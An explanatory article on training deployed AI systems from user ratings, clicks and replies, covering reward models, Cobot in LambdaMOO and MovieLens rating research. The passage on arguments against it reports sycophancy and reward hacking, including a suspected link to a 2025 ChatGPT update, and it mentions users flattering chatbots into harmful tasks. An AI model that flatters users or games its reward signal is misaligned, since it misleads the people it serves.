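# Learning from users' ratings and choices in deployed AI systems: what feedback costs users and what it teaches

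## How user feedback becomes a training signal

Learning from user feedback means changing an AI system according to how ordinary users react to its output while doing their own tasks. Their reactions range from deliberate star ratings to clicks they would have made anyway. Between 2000 and 2026, developers tried this with chat-room programs, film recommenders, search engines, translation systems, chatbots and coding assistants. The method appeals to them because a system with millions of users can collect reactions at almost no cost. But reactions that are easier to give tend to be less informative about quality and more likely to measure something else.

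### One reply, followed through the loop

When someone asks a chat assistant for an email turning down a wedding invitation, they might press the thumbs-up button under the draft. That is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. More likely, the user copies the draft into a mail program and leaves, and the developer infers that it was good enough to send. This is implicit feedback, which is inferred from something the user does anyway. Ordinary replies can also provide it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example of a user who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which implies that the first plot was not good enough. They study replies partly because asking people for ratings can disrupt what they are doing.

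The product's software then logs the event with the request and the draft, and a rule turns the log entry into a number, such as 1 for a copied draft, 0 for an ignored one and −1 for a complaint. The number is a reward signal when the system is trained to increase it. Somebody has to choose the rule, and the choice is rarely obvious. For example, "Shorter, please" could be a complaint or a normal step in writing an email.

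Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs the whole loop in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the steps for Cursor's coding model, Composer. Software in the editor translates users' actions into signals. The team collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result for regressions, and deploys it to users, whose reactions begin the next loop.

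The user with the wedding email saw only one draft and has nothing to compare it with. Researchers use the term "bandit feedback" for a reaction to the one output shown, without reactions to the alternatives. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) explains that the name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player learns what the chosen machine pays, but not what the others would have paid.

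Timing also matters, because feedback may concern a version of the system that the developer is no longer training. The policy is the rule that determines which output the system produces in a given situation. For a chatbot, it is usually the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible draft. On-policy data is feedback on outputs from the same version that the developer is now training. Cursor uses a five-hour cycle largely to keep its data on-policy. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that progress takes large batches.

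### Four things to do with the number

A developer can use feedback without training on it. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new version and the developer compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at in such tests: thumbs up and down, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of usage. The test doesn't change the model's weights, but if the company releases whichever version wins, feedback still influences how the model changes from one release to the next.

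The second use of feedback is to choose training examples. The developer keeps the outputs users responded well to and trains the model to imitate them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small language models on 30 tasks a day with simulated users, and each night fine-tuned them on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one arrangement, the judge was a separate, frozen model that read only the request and the user's reaction. It answered yes, no or unclear to whether the attempt was acceptable, and the small model learned nothing from an unclear reaction such as silence or "hmm".

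Both of those uses need a reaction to every output they judge. Fitting a reward model removes that limit. A reward model is trained on past feedback to predict the reward of outputs nobody has judged, rather as a bookseller who knows a customer's past purchases guesses whether they will like a new novel. In the standard version, people see two outputs and pick one, and the model has to explain their picks:

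P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores the reward model gives to outputs A and B, and σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The usual way to build a reward model, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single score, and adjust the whole model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A score of 3 means nothing on its own because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding five points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

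Clicks and copies do not arrive in pairs, and they have a further awkwardness, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put into one equation:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the response, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, and Y is 1 if the developer sees a copy, which happens only when both Y* and T are 1. A missing copy can therefore mean that the user disliked the response or that they liked it but didn't act. As an invented example, suppose users like 70% of responses, and liking and acting are independent within each kind of request. If users would copy 90% of the factual answers they liked, there is about a 19% chance that they liked an uncopied one. If they would copy only 20% of the casual replies they liked, the chance is 65%. A developer who counts every uncopied response as a failure will train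 the model away from conversation that people enjoyed. Wang and colleagues estimate both liking and the disposition to act, and correct for differences in the latter, though they tested the method on existing ratings, which they used to simulate who would act.

The last use is to update the policy directly. The basic rule, which Lambert gives in its original notation, is short:

change in weights = α (r − b) e

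Here r is the reward, b is a baseline, typically the average reward of recent outputs, α is a small positive step size, and e is the direction of weight change that makes this output more probable. The update makes an output more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, and the size of the update is proportional to the gap. If a copied draft earns a reward of 1, an ignored draft earns 0, and users copy half of all drafts, then b is 0.5, so a copied draft is 0.5 above the baseline and an ignored one is 0.5 below.

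The rule uses only the reward of the output shown, so it works with bandit feedback. Suppose the assistant writes a short draft with probability p and a long one with probability 1 − p. Over many users, the average push towards short drafts (on the log-odds scale) is proportional to p(1 − p)(r_short − r_long). The baseline cancels out of this average, but practitioners include it because it makes individual updates less variable. As in the pairwise model, the rewards affect the average only through their difference.

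In practice r often comes from a reward model, or from several signals with different weights, so the third and fourth uses overlap. Some methods do without r. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the user's next message instead. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers run the same model again with the complaint added to its input and measure how the probability of each word in the original answer changes. The superfluous words become less probable, and the change for each word takes the place of r − b. The method needs no rating or reward model, but it depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly.

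### Users and paid raters

The usual alternative to learning from users is paying people to judge outputs, which is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, and expects a team to throw out much of the early material. Experts cost more than casual labour. Mercor, a firm that hires professionals to grade AI work, advertises average pay of $86 an hour and says it took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026). At that rate, a judgement that takes six minutes costs $8.60 in pay alone. When a user copies an email, the developer only has to log the action.

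Developers who pay for ratings can have raters follow detailed instructions. Mercor's graders work from detailed rubrics, and buyers of preference data agree with the vendor on long documents that cover corner cases and priorities. Users get no such instructions, so a thumbs-down on a wedding email could mean that it was rude, that it was too long or that the page loaded slowly. Paid raters will also do work that users mostly will not. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the field, considers pairwise comparison plausible for paid labellers but not for real users of deployed systems, who express themselves in free-form language. This is slightly overstated, because ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks them to choose, but it holds for the great majority of exchanges.

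Raters' lack of training matters most when judging a reply takes expertise. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, then asked raters whether each reply endorsed the poster's account of what happened and who was to blame. Lay raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified. Lay raters also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friendly ones endorsed more and offered fewer other ways to see the situation. Because the lay raters were crowd workers and not the people who wrote the posts, the study isolates the effect of lacking training but doesn't test what the posters themselves would have noticed.

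Users know what they wanted and have to use the answer, so they have a stake in it that hired raters lack. Outsiders are bad at guessing what a user wanted. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared people's own labels for the emotions in their posts with labels from other people and language models. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stake can also distort judgement, because someone who puts an opinion into a question may prefer an answer that agrees with it. Lambert notes that practitioners have not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies.

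### What volume can repair

Two sums help in comparing signals that differ this much. The first concerns quantity:

information per output shown ≈ response rate × information per response

The response rate is the share of outputs that receive any feedback. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Preference bits measure how much a rating reveals about what the user prefers, and researchers have applied them to film ratings. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can carry at most one bit and usually carries less. If 95% of these ratings are thumbs-up, the maximum is 0.29 bits, because the developer would have guessed most of them. Such imbalance is common. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, notes that people teaching a learning agent tend to praise it far more than they criticise it.

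If 1% of replies get such a thumb rating, a thousand replies yield at most 2.9 bits. A much vaguer signal, worth 0.02 bits but readable in half of all replies, yields 10 bits. By this calculation, the vaguer signal provides more information in total, as early researchers hoped. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argued that judgements of translations are easier to obtain in large amounts than reference translations, so their quantity could compensate for their weakness.

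Quantity compensates for one kind of weakness only. Let each response equal the true quality of the output, plus a constant bias, plus random noise that averages out to zero. The average of n independent responses then misses the truth by an expected squared error of

bias² + variance/n

If responses have a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1, the expected squared error of their average is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 with a hundred responses and 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001 with a million. Ten thousand times as much data roughly halves the error, and no amount of data can bring it below 0.01, the square of the bias. A hundred unbiased responses with the same variance would give an error of 0.01, slightly better than the million. This is an argument for paying experts, but a limited one, because paid raters have biases of their own, such as preferring long answers and particular formatting.

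Much of the bias in user feedback comes from who responds and when. Hotel reviews come disproportionately from guests who had a wonderful stay or a dreadful one, and the same response bias affects any button that people are free to ignore. If every user is equally generous to every output, the generosity cancels in both formulas above, but bias does damage when users rate one kind of output more generously than it deserves. Training makes this worse than the simple sum suggests, because it shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, including the outputs with the most inflated scores.

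In Kongsilp's customer-service test, simulated users could see the conversation but not the database in which the agent was supposed to carry out their request, and they thanked it politely whether or not it had done so. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it selected were failures. Across 97 two-week runs on a separate shopping task, the share of failures among the training examples predicted the final result closely (a rank correlation of −0.81) and better than the number of examples did. The number of examples still mattered, because in longer runs models trained on clean but scarce examples got worse too.

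### Arguments for and against

The first argument for using these signals is scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that language models now use more computing power in serving users than in training, while developers typically discard the information in those conversations. Feedback from deployment is also more realistic, because it comes from real people with real tasks. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues observe that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A third argument, from principle, is that users should judge what serves them by their own standards rather than a vendor's rubric.

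Critics object that user feedback is biased and worry that training will exploit the bias. Reward hacking means raising the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, as when a shop assistant gets five-star reviews by begging customers for them. Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking that pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, as when a friend praises a hopeless business plan. OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to sycophancy in the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Supporters and critics of training on user feedback disagree less about theory than about how good the signals are. Jackson and colleagues hold that pursuing the reward makes a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and critics doubt that it does.

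Users can also manipulate the system. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot to coax it into harmful tasks, and a system trained on that praise would learn to comply.

Training on user feedback also raises an objection about consent, which better data does not answer. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, explicitly offered users free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. But someone who copies a chatbot's draft of an email about a wedding, intending to send it, may not know that the click is used for training. The log entry that makes the click useful also contains the user's request and whatever they disclosed about the wedding.

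## Cobot: a chat-room agent rewarded and punished by its users

Cobot was a program that took part in conversations in LambdaMOO, an online chat world. In May 2000 its developers at AT&T Labs gave users two commands, "reward" and "punish", to teach it what to say and when. Typing "punish" was a deliberate judgement, unlike copying a chatbot's draft, but users varied widely in how well they understood what the command did.

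### A living room made of text

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at the research centre Xerox PARC. It is a mansion that exists only as text, and users move between its rooms by typing. They can also type verbs. For example, "comfort buster" shows everyone in the room a line saying that the user comforts Buster. Users invented most of these verbs. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people.

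At first Cobot only responded to others. It counted who interacted with whom, reported the results on request, and answered remarks with sentences from documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that it became so popular that users competed for places on its list of favourite playmates. The developers then wanted it to speak unprompted. They expected hand-written rules for this to be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they decided to let users teach it.

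From 10 May 2000, Cobot chose one of nine actions every few minutes. One was to stay silent. Four started a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone shouts a phrase such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same joins in. One kind of roll call used a noun from the recent conversation, and the other used a verb phrase. The last two actions were to comment on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet") and to introduce two users Cobot had never seen interact.

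### Rewards and hugs

Users could give Cobot explicit feedback with the "reward" and "punish" commands, which sent it a positive or negative number. Repeating a command made the number larger. The developers also counted some verbs that LambdaMOO users already used on one another, such as "hug" for approval and "spank" for disapproval. Users had directed these verbs at Cobot long before it could learn from them. Using them took no extra effort, but people often did so playfully, so the developers gave them less weight than the explicit commands.

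Cobot credited any feedback to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently. It still answered questions and returned greetings, which were not among the nine, so it credited feedback on those replies to the wrong action. If Cobot announced that it wanted to discuss politics and a user then hugged it for answering a question about playmates, the hug counted as a reward for bringing up politics. Some users may also have hugged Cobot to climb the list of playmates, which ranked people by how much they interacted with it.

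### A separate policy for each user

Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, rather than pooling everyone's feedback to learn one policy for the whole room. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues explain in *Cobot* that people's tastes plainly differed, and that a pooled system would have had to learn from the data how much it mattered who was there. With fewer than 700 examples a month, a single policy that tracked which of about 250 people were present would have learned slowly. The developers wanted faster learning because they expected users to lose interest unless they could see their training take effect. They also expected a few enthusiasts to supply far more feedback than anyone else, and did not want those people's tastes to determine how Cobot behaved with everyone.

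For the method of mixing, they refer to a paper by one of the team. Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the problem that one person's rewards are not comparable with another's. Someone who habitually gives rewards twice as large should not get twice the control. Shelton therefore has the system cast votes on behalf of each person present:

P(action a in situation x) = Σ effort(x) × vote(a, x) / Σ effort(x)

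The sums run over the people present. Each person's votes in a situation add up to 1, and so does each person's effort across all situations, so the system can give someone more say in one situation only by giving them less in another. Suppose one person wants a particular action 99% of the time, nine others are indifferent among all nine actions, and everyone puts in equal effort. A plain average of their wishes gives that action a probability of about 20%, compared with 11% if the person who favours it leaves.

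Shelton's method also keeps what a person wants separate from how the system votes for them. Suppose Ann wants only roll calls, while Bob wants roll calls half the time and silence the other half. When both are present, the system can give Bob the mixture he wants by casting his whole vote for silence. If Ann then leaves and the vote stays the same, Bob gets only silence. Because the system has an estimate of Bob's preference, it can work out a new vote without further training. It looks for a set of votes in which no person could do better by changing their own, so nobody gains by misrepresenting what they want. This protects the room from a heavy trainer, but only if each account belongs to a different person.

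### Five months in the Living Room

By 10 October 2000, Cobot had taken 63,123 of these actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Of these, 3,171, or about 5%, received at least one reward or punishment, with feedback coming from 254 users in all. If typically only one person responded, in a room of five to twenty, each person reacted to between 0.25% and 1% of the actions they could have reacted to.

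A few users gave much of the feedback. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 feedback events or fewer and only 15 gave 50 or more. The most active, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, or 19% of the total. In a system that pooled everyone's feedback, User M's liking for roll calls would have affected how the agent behaved with other users.

Cobot learned User M's preference for roll calls almost perfectly. Its policy for User M chose them with probability 0.99, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever User M was in the room. User S, who gave just 69 feedback events, preferred comments on the state of the room. The policy for User S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for an even choice among nine actions. Each policy's ranking of the actions closely matched the order in which that user had rewarded them.

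For the great majority of users, however, the policy stayed close to choosing evenly among the actions. Excluding User M, the average user gave about ten rewards or punishments, hardly more than one for each action. Isbell and colleagues point out that these users may also have had no strong or consistent preferences, and with so little feedback there is no way to tell whether a user was indifferent or had a preference and didn't express it.

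In a few cases the learned preferences depended on the situation. User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there. This user seemed to want different things from Cobot in private than in the Living Room.

### Why the average reward fell

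A learning system of this kind is supposed to collect more reward as it improves, but Cobot's average reward per action fell. Users were giving less feedback of both kinds, rewards and punishments. The researchers added up the two without regard to sign, and that total fell too. It would not have fallen if users had only switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users' tastes changed. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them when it was new could later irritate them. The other is that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Once Cobot mostly did what they wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish occasional mistakes. The evidence is that Users M and S gave feedback less and less often even as Cobot came to follow their wishes.

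A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a user likes only one of the nine actions. At first Cobot takes that action 11% of the time and the user rewards it half the time, so the average reward is 0.055 per action. Later Cobot takes it 99% of the time, but the user is now content and rewards it only one time in fifty, so the average is about 0.02. The average reward has fallen by nearly two-thirds, even though Cobot takes the action the user likes nine times as often.

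Two people are weak evidence, and both may have grown tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that fatigue could explain why trainers give less feedback over time, but they also report an experiment whose results fatigue cannot explain. They told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal, and showed it behaving that way twice. On the third walk every dog behaved in the "alright" way, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Participants were judging the same step against the dog's usual behaviour. However, they had to set a slider after every step, so the experiment does not show that satisfied trainers stop giving feedback.

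It does suggest why they might. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A = Q − V

The advantage is Q − V, where Q is the value of the action the learner has just taken and V is the average value of what it currently does in that situation. Once the learner always takes the best action, V equals Q and the advantage is zero, so the teacher has no feedback left to give. This subtraction is much like r − b in the basic policy-update rule, except that the person does it before giving feedback.

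A system that treats each reward as an exact measure of how good an action was can therefore unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, a method that learns to predict how much reward a person will give for each action. They trained a robot to stand still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stood still. They rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the robot lowered its estimate of how much reward it would get for standing still.

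Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether bad behaviour increases feedback, as it should if good behaviour reduces it. They had students train a program to play Tetris. In one version, the program chose moves it rated as worse whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent, and this led trainers to give more feedback overall. It was unclear whether this affected how well the program learned to play. A developer who judged a system by how much feedback it attracted could end up preferring one that provoked its users.

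### What to make of silence

Users may stop giving feedback out of annoyance as well as satisfaction. LambdaMOO has a "gag" command that hides everything a chosen user or object says, and anyone who used it on Cobot had no further reason to punish it. In the log, that person would look the same as a satisfied user.

Some later researchers tried to give silence a fixed meaning. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), 26 people judged a Pac-Man player's moves and stayed silent on 30% of them on average. A learning program did better when it counted silence as approval than when it counted silence as criticism, even if the teachers had been told that it would count silence as criticism. But the recorded moves were fairly good, and a program that assumed every move was good also beat one that assumed every move was bad, so the advantage may come more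 from the quality of the moves than from what the teachers meant. Loftin et al. (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that some trainers withhold feedback to show that an action was right and others to show that it was wrong. Their programs learned faster by inferring which kind of trainer they had. Kongsilp's more cautious approach is to learn nothing from silence.

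Cobot's records suggest that a user's silence should be interpreted using that user's past behaviour. If someone has given hundreds of rewards and Cobot now does what they rewarded, their silence is weak evidence that they are content, whereas silence from someone who has given three rewards in five months is evidence of very little. Counting every silence as a reward of zero ignores this difference, and is especially misleading if the developer compares average rewards in May and October.

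Isbell and colleagues therefore measured progress by checking whether each policy ranked the actions in the same order as the user's rewards, and whether Cobot's behaviour changed when that user came in. These are sound tests of whether Cobot learned what people had rewarded, but they cannot show whether people enjoyed the result, because the standard of success comes from the same rewards that Cobot trained on.

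### No second LambdaMOO

The developers had no control to compare Cobot with, such as a version that chose among the nine actions at random on alternate days. They therefore could not tell whether the training made Cobot better company, because they could not separate the effects of learning from those of novelty, changing tastes or a different mix of people in the room. Nobody could repeat the experiment either, because there was only one LambdaMOO and its residents had already met Cobot. The developers called the results "preliminary but compelling" in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000).

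The setting was also unusually favourable for teaching Cobot. LambdaMOO's residents were curious and technically skilled, many had known one another for years, and they were used to experimenting with programs built by other users. Even there, most people who tried the commands soon lost interest. Others had never wanted Cobot in the Living Room and complained that it filled the room with noise.

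## MovieLens and Netflix: what a rating costs and what it tells

Most people who tried Cobot's commands soon lost interest, and its developers could only guess why. Researchers who build film recommenders have looked more closely at why people do or don't give feedback, because their systems depend on ratings. Much of this work concerns MovieLens, a free University of Minnesota website where users rate films they have seen. The site uses everyone's ratings to predict which other films each user will like, so a rating helps the person who gives it and, to some extent, other users. Rating films also takes time, and some people enjoy it more than others.

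### When to stop rating

In 2005, Harper, Li and colleagues, in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, treated rating as something people do for as long as it is worth their while. In a simplified form of their model, a user who has rated x films gets

utility = γx^β + fx + h − cx

The term x^β is the quality of the user's recommendations, and γ is how much the user values that quality. Each rating gives the user an amount of fun f and takes an amount c of time and effort. The term h covers other pleasures of the site, such as browsing. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, so each rating improves the recommendations less than the one before. β is higher for people with unusual tastes. Once the quality of the recommendations reaches a ceiling, further ratings do not improve it.

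Below the ceiling, the user does best to stop where one more rating would bring exactly as much as it costs. To find that point, take the derivative of utility with respect to x and set it to zero:

βγx^(β−1) + f − c = 0

Solving for x gives the optimal number of ratings:

x* = (βγ / (c − f))^(1/(1−β))

Suppose the effort of rating a film costs a user 3 cents and the fun is worth 2 cents, with γ at 40 cents and β at 0.5. Then x* is (0.5 × 40 / 1)², or 400 films. If a better page cuts the effort to 2.5 cents, x* rises to 1,600, the same as if the value of recommendations had doubled. Saving half a cent has such a large effect because fun already offsets most of the effort, so the saving halves the difference between them. If the fun exceeds the effort, the formula no longer applies and the user rates every film they can remember. Once a user's recommendations can't get any better, only fun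 and effort affect whether they rate more films.

The formula leaves out any benefit to other people. MovieLens might gain a lot from this user's 401st rating, especially if it is for an obscure film, but a user who acts only for themselves will not give it.

Harper and colleagues tested the model on 357 users who answered a survey in the summer of 2004. Using the survey and the site's records, they explained 34% of the variation in how many films people had rated (on a logarithmic scale). People rated fewer films if rating took them more effort, and more films if they had unusual tastes or scored highly for fun. How much they valued recommendations was not statistically significantly related to how many films they rated, even though 92% named recommendations among their top three reasons for using the site.

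This is weak evidence that users don't rate for the sake of better recommendations. Many respondents refused to put a price on a free service or answered $0, so the researchers had to estimate the value from people's habits. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.23 with the prices users reported, and errors that large can hide a real relationship. Fun, on the other hand, could appear related to rating even if it wasn't. The researchers calculated the fun score partly from how often people held rating sessions, so it was likely to go up with the number of ratings whether or not anyone was having fun. The respondents were also enthusiasts, with a median of 556 ratings each. If many of them had reached the ceiling, the model predicts that better recommendations would no longer motivate them.

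The results still changed the researchers' plans. They had expected that the best way to get more ratings was to show users how much their ratings helped others. They now thought it might work better to make rating more enjoyable, with games and better tools for making lists.

### Telling users what their ratings are worth

In 2006 MovieLens received about 30,000 ratings a week, yet more than a fifth of its films had too few ratings for personal recommendations. Rashid, Ling and colleagues (2006), in *Motivating Participation by Displaying the Value of Contribution*, tried showing people how much their ratings would help. They gave each of 160 users a list of 150 films that the user had probably seen, with up to three smiling faces beside each title. Depending on the group, more faces meant that a rating would do more for the user's own recommendations, for all MovieLens users, for fans of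 a genre the user liked, or for fans of a genre the user disliked. In a control group, the faces showed only how likely the user was to have seen the film.

Users rated the most films when the faces showed the benefit to other fans of a favourite genre. They had a 15.8% chance of rating any given film, or about 24 of the 150. The figure was 10.2% when the faces showed the benefit to all users and 7.4% in the control group. Showing users the benefit to themselves had no visible effect, at 7.2%, although this group was the keenest to have the faces on the regular site. The figure was lowest, at 5.9%, for users who saw the benefit to fans of a genre they disliked, but those faces may have pointed them to films they had no opinion about.

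Rashid and colleagues suspect that users did not believe the faces indicating that their recommendations would improve. After a couple of hundred ratings, people may have noticed that further ones made little difference. This limit on the benefit of rating is the ceiling in the economic model, and it fits the survey result. However, the experiment had 32 people in each group and lasted a single session, so it cannot establish whether the effect would last.

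*Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, by Chen, Harper and colleagues, reports a larger trial, in which the researchers sent newsletters to 398 volunteers in June 2005. One group learned how many films they had rated and the median for people who had joined at about the same time. A control group received only facts about their own ratings, such as their average score for comedies. The researchers compared the month before the newsletter with the month after.

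Users below the median went from 4.2 ratings a month to 26.4, an increase of 530%, while comparable users in the control group hardly changed. Users above the median went from 50.0 to 19.0, a fall of 62%. The newsletter may not have caused this fall, because heavy raters in the control group also slowed down and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. The fall also came entirely from recent members, whose ratings dropped by an average of 108 a month. Longer-standing members above the median rated as much as before or more. Newcomers probably rate in a burst when they join and then slow down, regardless of what they are told.

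The three subgroups (below, around and above the median) were about the same size, so these users averaged about 19 ratings a month both before and after the newsletter, while the control group fell from 18.1 to 12.2. The comparison seems to have prevented an overall decline and shifted the work towards people who had done less of it. This shift is useful in itself for a recommender because, as with Cobot's heaviest trainers, a system that learns mostly from a few enthusiasts learns little about everyone else.

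A third group received a "net benefit" score, which the researchers calculated from the economic model, along with the average score. People who learned that they benefited more than average from MovieLens did more to help other users. They made 94% of the group's new entries in the film database, though entries took a median of 90 seconds each and brought them almost no benefit.

The volunteers were all committed users who had already rated an average of 495 films, compared with 113 across the whole site, so the trial does not show how to persuade people who never rate. It also measured the number of ratings but not their accuracy, and someone who learns that they are behind can catch up by rating carelessly.

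### Seconds per film

In the economic model, the cost of a rating is a single number, but a designer can change it by choosing a different scale. Sparling and Sen measured this effect in *Rating*. In February 2010, 348 people completed their online survey and gave 12,847 ratings of films and Amazon product reviews. Each person used four scales: a "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars, and a slider from 0 to 100.

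| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per product review | Share of items rated | Satisfaction with scale (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Like" button | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 2.78 |
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| Slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

Finer scales took longer, but rating a film with thumbs was only 0.18 seconds faster than with stars, and the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant. People liked the stars much better. If liking a scale makes rating more fun, stars could raise f by more than they raise c.

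The "like" button was quickest partly because people used it less. Users couldn't express dislike with it, so if they didn't click it, they might have disliked the film or never seen it. Sparling and Sen estimated that people had an opinion on about 70% of the items, so nearly half of those opinions went unrecorded.

The times are averages over all the films on a page, including skipped ones, so each film that someone rated took longer. The survey also awarded points for speed. On MovieLens itself, which did not, Chen and colleagues found that the median user took 9 seconds to rate a popular film.

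People rating product reviews had to read the text first, and reading took most of the time. Sparling and Sen point out that if users spend a long time on an item anyway, the extra time to rate it may be negligible. A simpler scale saves the largest share of rating time when people rate from memory, as with films, music and books.

People also rated faster when they felt strongly. On the star scale, they took about 2.5 seconds longer to give a review three stars than to give one star. Longer reviews took more time at every rating, but length added the least time for reviews rated one or five stars. People seem to have stopped reading carefully once they had made up their minds.

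### Measuring what a rating tells

A quick rating scale is only worthwhile if its ratings still carry enough information about users' preferences. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) proposed measuring this information in preference bits, defining a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one valued something.

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the researchers compared two ratings that the same person gave to the same film at different times. They calculated the mutual information between the two, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

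I(R₁; R₂) = Σ P(r₁, r₂) log₂ [P(r₁, r₂) / (P(r₁) P(r₂))]

The sum runs over every possible pair of ratings. If a person's first rating does not help predict the second, the two probabilities inside the logarithm are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose that half of all ratings are thumbs-up and that people repeat their earlier verdict 86% of the time. Then 43% of pairs are two thumbs-up, 43% are two thumbs-down, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 7%. If the ratings were unrelated, each of the four combinations would make up 25%. The formula gives 0.86 × log₂(0.43/0.25) + 0.14 × log₂(0.07/0.25), or about 0.42 bits, compared with 1 bit if people always repeated their earlier verdict.

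This figure is a minimum, because a noisy rating carries less information about another noisy rating than about the preference behind both. In the example, if each person has a fixed like or dislike and sometimes clicks the wrong thumb, errors in 7.6% of ratings would produce the 86% agreement. A single rating would then carry about 0.61 bits about the true preference, nearly 50% more than the estimate.

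The method assumes that a person's taste stays the same between the two ratings and that only taste connects them. If people remember what they clicked and repeat it to be consistent, the estimate will be too high. If their tastes change, it will be too low.

Kluver and colleagues applied the method to existing film ratings on three scales. Each rating carried 0.423 bits on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale (five stars with half-stars). The information per rating nearly doubled from two points to six but did not increase from six to ten. More options let people express finer differences, but people also choose less consistently between neighbouring ratings.

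The researchers divided the information in a rating by the time it takes to give and got 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale. The first figure is 0.423 bits divided by the 3.91 seconds that Sparling and Sen measured for thumbs. The second implies 4.33 seconds per rating. Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale, but it plausibly falls between their stars and their slider. At these rates, a user who spends a minute rating films gives about 6.5 bits with thumbs and 11.3 with half-stars, which make a ten-point scale. Both totals are too high because people skipped many of the films in the timing study, but that affects the two scales in much the same way.

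The finer scale therefore gives much more information per second of a user's time. However, few people set aside time to rate as many items as they can. They decide each time whether to rate, and a scale that looks easier might get far more of them to respond. A survey cannot measure this effect, because its participants have already agreed to give ratings.

### Netflix gives up its stars

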